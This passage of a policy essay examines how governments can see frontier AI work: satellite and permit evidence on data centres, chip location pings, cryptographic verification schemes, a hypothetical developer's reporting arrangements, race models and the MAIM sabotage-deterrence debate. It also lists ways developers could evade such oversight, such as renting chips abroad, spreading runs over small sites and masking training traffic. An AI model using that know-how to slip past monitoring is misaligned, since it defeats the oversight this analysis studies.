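The last step can add a bigger error, because the analyst often has to guess which chips are inside. Epoch AI's estimate of 81,000 H100 equivalents for Huawei's site at Horinger assumes the site uses Huawei's own chips. With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, the same site would have about 200,000 H100 equivalents. A Chinese site using smuggled American chips could therefore have much more computing power than it appears to have.

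Horinger also shows how closely outsiders can follow a Chinese site. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to October 2023, 20 months before the first building was running. In March 2026 it judged that a second building wasn't yet at full capacity, because a crane still stood over it and no water vapour was rising from its cooling towers. By May, cars were parked outside and the fans appeared as coloured smears in the image, a sign that they were turning, because satellites record different colours a moment apart.

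These images let a government check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data centre that Khazna, the G42 subsidiary, was building in Ajman, in the Emirates. Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the owner had been offered permits for 15.

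The Federation thinks satellite images are better for following construction than for finding unknown sites or tracking finished ones. Judging by Horinger, analysts can sometimes tell from the fans whether a finished building is running, but not whether it is being used for training or inference, because the same fans cool both. Epoch AI also uses heat images from drones to see when equipment is working. A government couldn't easily fly drones over a rival's data centre, though its own satellites may carry heat sensors.

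Permits add detail that photographs don't show. American air-quality permits usually list the number and size of a site's backup generators, and some applications include blueprints and the owner's name. Local governments put some of these documents online, where anyone in Beijing can read them. Other countries publish them less consistently, so China might find it harder to follow an American developer's plans if the developer built in Abu Dhabi instead of Texas.

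### Following the chips

Sales figures give an outside government a total to compare with the sites it has found. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a world total that Epoch AI built from financial reports and analysts' estimates. When Epoch AI started its public map of data centres in November 2025, the map covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. It covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% by September 2026, and 46% by early December. More than half of the world's AI computing power is probably missing from the best public map. Governments with spy satellites and customs records can presumably locate more of it.

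Sales figures don't show where smuggled chips end up. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security has so few resources that it finds smuggling almost impossible to stop. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* noted in September 2026 that location checks had become a key proposal for enforcing export controls.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a security mechanism on advanced American chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and a choice of methods, including site audits and "pings" (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

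A ping is a signal a chip sends to report its location when it comes online. A server could check that location by timing the chip's reply to a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make a chip seem farther from the server, but couldn't make it seem nearer without getting another device to answer in its place.

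The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, but it already sells a tool that lets customers monitor chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits, which could give a smuggler time to move chips before inspectors arrive.

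Congress may pass the bill as part of the annual defence act. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for that act (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The group probably includes this bill.

Location checks would show Washington which country a chip was in, but not who was using it. They also wouldn't cover Huawei's chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that a developer can get around such checks by renting computing power in another jurisdiction. If Alibaba trained a model on rented chips in Malaysia, every chip could pass the check because it was in the place listed on its export papers.

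### What the other side would have to agree to

Espionage could reveal much more, since a spy might copy test results, internal messages or even the weights of an unreleased model, and an ally might share what its own spies had found. But Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in the Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance*, doubt that spying and hacking could give a state reliable, continuous access to the details of everything a rival computes. They conclude that methods a state can use alone mainly show the "broad shape" of another's activities, such as its investments in computing and power. Those methods can still expose undeclared sites, but a government needs the other side's cooperation to check the work itself.

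The study's main scheme would let one state check another's computations without seeing its secrets:

1. Equipment in the inspected state's data centre turns the programs, data and weights in use into short codes. These codes, called cryptographic commitments, don't reveal the files, but an altered file would no longer match its code.
2. The two states jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. The inspected state sends its encrypted files there, and the computers check them against the codes.
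3. The other state's secret tests run on the files, and only the results come out.
4. Inspectors and monitoring equipment make sure that no hardware at the original site bypasses the system.

A foreign government could presumably use such tests to learn what a model can do, including an unreleased one if the agreement covered it.

Some of the necessary hardware already exists. Leading AI chips increasingly have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result. The alternative is new equipment attached to the network. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install this equipment in as little as several months, but they don't know how long a large-scale rollout would take. New mechanisms inside the chips would take several years.

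| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

MacAskill's treaty project would need two of these agreements. Members could already check how the project used their pooled chips, but they couldn't reliably check whether another member was keeping its promise not to do large training runs at home.

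The study assumes that developers can split a run between distant sites with little loss, so its scheme has to cover small data centres too. Other experts disagree about whether hardware checks between states would work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that estimates of what they would take ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The Board also thinks a capable state could probably break today's confidential computing.

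### Many sites, few owners

Sites below 100 megawatts are hard to find from above, and more efficient chips now let them do more computation. A 90-megawatt site with chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2 would have the equivalent of about 106,000 H100s, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in 12 weeks. With chips like those at Horinger, the same site would take nearly seven months. The largest training runs are probably now too large for such a site, but a government could miss a site that was training a model comparable to the best of 2025.

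If the government finds every site, a large number of sites is less of a problem. Epoch AI's power estimate for one site is usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but the total for 20 equal sites would typically be within 10% if the errors were unrelated. In practice, a mistake in the cooling model could skew all the estimates in the same direction.

In Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that fears about monitoring were overstated. They said only around a dozen companies owned enough computing power to train frontier models, even across several sites, so a government could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies also record how much computing each customer uses, and linking the sites would require large, visible fibre projects.

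In 2026, five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Adding SpaceXAI, Huawei, G42 and a few big Chinese technology companies would bring the list to not much more than a dozen.

It would take an outside government much longer to work out which sites matter in China. By mid-2024, Chinese organisations had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres, with 856 entities involved, according to Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025). Most of the sites are probably too small for frontier training, and many of the entities are presumably builders or investors rather than owners.

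A government also can't learn who uses the chips at a site just from knowing who owns the site. Epoch AI lists a 473-megawatt site in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, under the name of a data-centre company, DayOne, but doesn't list whose models run there. The site's power capacity for computing is almost three times Horinger's.

Heim and Pilz's argument works best for a government with legal power over the owners. The US government could order Amazon to hand over purchase and customer records. The Chinese government could read Amazon's published accounts, but they wouldn't show which customer was training a model. Even a government with access to one cloud company's records could miss a training run split among several companies. Kryś and colleagues think the companies could detect such a run from network traffic if they shared information, but developers might hide the pattern by exchanging updates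 less often or less regularly.

Fibre construction is also becoming a weaker clue, because low-communication training can use much slower links, as Google DeepMind's 2026 test showed with a small model. Transformer warned that developers may also need fewer big sites as they do more second-stage training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that regulations must be designed to catch developers who spread out their hardware to avoid registration and monitoring.

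When a developer spreads its sites across borders, outside governments gain potential sources, because each host government learns about the site on its soil and can tell its allies. If a developer has sites in five countries, any of those five governments could pass on what it knows.

### Why computing power doesn't reveal capability

Released models are outsiders' best evidence of what a developer can do. Epoch AI's database of more than 3,200 AI systems lists details such as training computation, model size and hardware. A government can also test most released models itself, but the developer may be able to do more than the results show.

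Computing power is a poor basis for estimating what a model can do. A site's chip count limits the size of a training run, but a developer with better algorithms can get a stronger model from the same computation. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, a developer that needed a 90-megawatt site for 12 weeks could train an equally capable model in the same time with 30 megawatts a year later, and 10 megawatts the year after that. This rate is hypothetical, but any steady improvement means that a government has to look for smaller and smaller sites.

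A satellite image of a data centre would not have shown in early 2026 that Anthropic had a model as good at hacking as Mythos. Most governments learned about the model when the company announced it. A government can decide which buildings to threaten without that information, but it needs it to prepare its hospitals and banks for attacks by such a model.

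## Would any one government still have the full picture?

Probably no government has the full picture now. The US government relies mainly on what American developers choose to tell it, and it has no legal power over Chinese developers. Moving data centres abroad would change this less than one might expect, because most of the people who know what a model can do would stay in the developer's home country.

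### One developer, four arrangements

Suppose that an American developer called Larch trains a model on chips equivalent to 500,000 H100s and finishes in June. Tests in California show that the model is exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. Larch keeps it for its own researchers and goes on selling an older, weaker one. Its chips could be in any of four arrangements:

- All at home: every site is in the United States.
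- Own sites abroad: half the chips are in Canada, in data centres that Larch runs itself.
- Rented sites abroad: half the chips are in Canada, in data centres that a Canadian company owns and runs.
- Treaty project: Larch works for a project like MacAskill's. Half the chips are in the United States and half are spread over the other founding countries, including Canada. Each founder holds part of the encrypted weights.

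The table gives a hypothetical example of what the home state, a host state and an outside rival would know in August. It assumes that US law makes developers report large training runs, test results and finished models, and lets inspectors into American sites. No general federal law does this today. It also assumes that Canada has no such law, and that the treaty lets every founder see test results, which MacAskill's draft doesn't specify.

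| Arrangement | Government | Sites | Work | Capabilities | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at home | United States | All, from permits and inspections | All, from reports it can check on site | All, from test results Larch must send | All, because Larch must list them |
| Own sites abroad | United States | All, because Larch must list them | All, from Larch's reports and logs | All, from test results Larch must send | All, because Larch must list them |
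| Own sites abroad | Canada | Those in Canada, from permits and meters | A rough idea, from power use | The older model only, by using it | None, because Larch owes it no report |
| Rented sites abroad | United States | All, because Larch must list them | Larch's account only, because it can't order the operator to show its records | All, from test results Larch must send | All, because Larch must list them |
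| Rented sites abroad | Canada | Those in Canada, from permits and the operator | Size and length of jobs there, from the operator's records | The older model only, because Larch encrypts the new one | A hint at most, when a long job ends |
| Any of the above | China | Most large ones, from satellite images | Very little, because the fans look the same for any work | The older model only, if it can get access | None, short of spying |
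| Treaty project | United States | All, as a member | All, from the project's reports | All, from the project's test results | All, because the project belongs to its members |
| Treaty project | Canada | All, as a member | All, from the project's reports | All, from the project's test results | All, because the project belongs to its members |
| Treaty project | China | Most large ones, from satellite images | Little beyond the project's published aims | Restricted use of its models, if China stops its own frontier training | None, short of spying |

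The United States knows the same amount about Larch's capabilities and unreleased models in every arrangement, because the test results come from an office in California whether the chips are in Texas or Ontario.

When a developer trains models abroad, it is harder for the US government to check the developer's reports. If Larch left a training run out of its reports, inspectors at a site in Texas could find it in the logs or the electricity records. At Larch's own site in Ontario, the US government could still order the company to hand over the logs, but it would need Canada's permission to send inspectors. At a rented site there, the best evidence would be the Canadian operator's records, which the US government would have to ask Canada for. A government therefore loses almost nothing when its developers build abroad if it trusts them to report honestly, but otherwise it should care a lot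 about who runs the site.

Without the reporting law, the United States would know only what Larch chose to share about its models, even if every chip were in Texas. It would learn more with the law in place and every chip in Canada.

The treaty project makes the biggest difference to Canada, which gets full test results while hosting fewer chips than in the other foreign arrangements. But because the weights are split, Canada couldn't decrypt a stored model to run its own tests unless five other founders agreed, so it would have to rely on the project's tests. China could also improve its position by joining. In the plan Forethought published, MacAskill encourages China to join and gives a board seat to any country with more than 1% of the investment.

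### What would break up the view

Suppose a Chinese developer finishes a model as strong as Larch's in July. Washington knows about Larch's model and Beijing can find out about the Chinese one, but neither government can require the other's developer to report. Each foreign frontier developer adds models that Washington can't demand reports on. A successful frontier project by the middle powers would probably leave Washington with a less complete picture than dozens of American-run data centres abroad would.

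A host state's laws could also limit what the home state sees. If Canada forbade companies to give foreign governments any record of work done on its soil, Larch would face the same kind of legal conflict over its logs that companies face over files covered by the CLOUD Act. But the test results would still be in California unless Larch tested the model in Canada, using a Canadian subsidiary's staff, and kept the results there. A blocking law could therefore hide more from the home state when the researchers move abroad along with the chips.

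Often, more than one government could question someone at a site. Richardson and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the 775 data-centre projects in their study involved a foreign government or company. But they found both American and Chinese operators in only five countries: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. In most host countries, then, the American and Chinese governments couldn't both use their own operators to check what was happening there.

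### Why a fifth of the chips isn't a fifth of the knowledge

If a developer's chips are split evenly among five countries, the developer can still send the same test results to all five governments, or to none of them. A government's share of the chips therefore doesn't determine how much it learns. In the example, Canada hosts half of Larch's chips but has no right to any test results.

The weights aren't split between sites the way the chips are, either. Most ways of dividing a run leave a full copy at every site, however small, but a host would have to steal its copy to learn anything from it.

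What governments actually know about frontier AI is just as uneven. The United States hosts most of the world's AI computing power but has no general right to see test results, while Britain tested Mythos early despite hosting no known frontier training. Chip counts by country show who could train a large model, but they are a poor guide to which governments know what the models can do.

### Is it safer if nobody sees everything?

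One argument for dividing the view among several governments is that none of them could then build up a secret lead. If only Washington knew about Larch's new model, it could use the model against other countries' computers before they had repaired the flaws. Partners could also catch one another's mistakes. If Canada saw a site running at full capacity for three months and the American reports listed no training run there, it could ask why.

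These benefits disappear if each government sees a different part of the picture and keeps it to itself. Canadian officials might notice that a long job had ended, and Chinese analysts might see that the cooling fans were running, without either learning that the model could hack a power station. If the United States also had no reporting law, perhaps nobody outside Larch would know about that ability until something went wrong.

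Rivals may also guess wrongly about what they can't see. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the atomic bomb as an example. American scientists kept working on it despite worries about safety, partly because they didn't know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

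But better information can make a race more dangerous too. In the paper's model, two states compete to build a risky technology, and each decides how careful to be on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a state down:

performance = capability − care

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead in performance))

The number *m* sets how much a small lead matters. The winner's chance of avoiding disaster equals its level of care, so a winner with a care level of 0.9 has a 10% chance of disaster.

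This example assumes that two equally capable states both choose a care level of 0.9, and that losing is as bad for them as a disaster. Each has a 50% chance of winning and a 45% chance of winning safely. If *m* is 1 and one state cuts its care to 0.8, its chance of winning rises only to 52% and its chance of winning safely falls to 42%, so the cut isn't worth it. If *m* is 10, the same cut raises its chance of winning to 73% and its chance of winning safely to 58%, so both states have a strong reason to cut corners.

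A state that knows it is far ahead has no such reason. With a lead of 1 and an *m* of 10, it is almost certain to win anyway, so taking less care would only make a disaster more likely. Learning about a rival therefore makes a race safer when the gap turns out to be wide and more dangerous when it is narrow. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the safety benefit is larger overall, except when small leads are highly decisive.

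*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reached the opposite result with an earlier model, in which the danger increases the more the teams know about one another's capabilities. But that model assumes that the best performer always wins, the extreme case of a decisive race, so the two results are fairly consistent.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people in almost every field. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe in the model. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause rational in more cases, because neither state can be sure that racing will succeed. This uncertainty is about the technology itself, so it gives governments no reason to hide their projects from each other.

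Whether the United States and China are safer knowing how close they are in AI depends on how much a few months' lead is worth. If a small lead lasts and brings dominance, knowing that they are close could push both to take more risks. If the country behind can catch up before the leader gains much, both are probably safer knowing.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think a small lead in AI could be decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they propose a way to stop anyone from using one, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and expecting this would give countries less reason to try. The rivals might begin by secretly degrading training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and eventually attacks on targets unrelated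 to AI.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering an attack. MAIM requires a country to work out how close a rival's research is to success, which is harder than recognising that a nuclear attack has happened. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that such a regime would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to sabotage it.

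Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that the activity most worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. An outside rival would struggle to spot this. Much of the work would be inference, so a data centre running AI researchers would probably look the same from above as one serving customers. China's best information about Larch is about its sites, but a recursion would take place inside them and involve models that Larch hasn't released.

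Critics have focused on this weakness. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two possible errors. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new design that let China pull ahead with ordinary equipment. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though they were presumably watching Chinese AI closely. Spying to reduce these errors could cause a crisis, because a country that steals enough to judge a rival's progress may also steal enough to copy it.

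*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections. But a country can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect it. MIRI would instead forbid a much earlier step that is easier to see, such as making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in data centres for frontier training.

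Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without their plan. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave rivals time to notice. They also argue that a vague threat can deter. For example, nobody knows exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested this by taking the grid down.

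Governments would spy on and misjudge one another even without MAIM, but a government that has promised to attack when a rival gets too close is under more pressure to act on a wrong guess. This is Mazarr's main worry in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He and two colleagues at the think tank RAND had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that the threat would work. He gets this by multiplying a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then use sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The inputs are one person's judgement, but they show how many conditions the threat depends on.

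### What spreading the sites would do to the threat

Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay "visible and vulnerable". Spreading a project over many sites would probably make it less of both.

Suppose saboteurs have an 80% chance of stopping any one site, which is a serious threat to a project with only one. If the project had five equal sites and each attack succeeded or failed independently, the saboteurs would stop all five only 33% of the time, so the project could usually continue more slowly. MIRI doubts that delay alone would deter a country that hoped to gain lasting dominance. It notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached.

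If quieter sabotage stopped working, a rival could resort only to missile strikes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that a deterrent based only on missile threats would be dangerously unstable. A Chinese strike on Larch's data centre in Ontario would also be an attack on Canada, and an American strike on a Chinese developer's rented chips in Malaysia would also be an attack on Malaysia. This might make China and the United States more reluctant to strike, but it would bring more governments into any war that followed.

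AI Frontiers also expects that monitoring many laboratories and worksites would stretch intelligence services. Host governments could share what they know, but Canada couldn't tell Beijing whether Larch had started a recursion.

A government's view of MAIM should affect how it wants data centres built. Delaney suggests that people who want the threat to work should put data centres in remote places and not give them the strongest cybersecurity. People who want the United States to race ahead instead should strengthen its data centres and invest in distributed training.

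Mazarr rejects the threat of sabotage and wants AI infrastructure dispersed, concealed and well defended. He also wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise relies on resilience rather than on slowing AI down. Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI, but if China hid its sites too, each country's concealment would defeat the other's intelligence work. He thinks the danger is tolerable because superintelligence will arrive through many small, uneven steps, so neither side will face a single moment when it has to strike or lose.

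Sites can be dispersed without being hidden, however. The United States could spread them among its allies and tell China where they all were. The sites would be hard to destroy, and China would be less likely to mistake an ordinary data centre for a secret one, though it still wouldn't know what the models could do.

A treaty could provide some of that information. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a deal in which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs in advance and let monitors check them. Each would get some warning without having to stop training. But access that reassures a rival can also reveal secrets, and a country that expects its lead to last has little reason to give warning. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year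 left out underground tests, which most needed inspections.

Spreading sites across countries would make such a deal harder to negotiate. Daley notes that a real agreement would need the cooperation of other countries that host chips, cloud services and distributed training. If Larch rented half its chips from a Canadian company, the United States and China would need Canada's agreement to let monitors into those sites.
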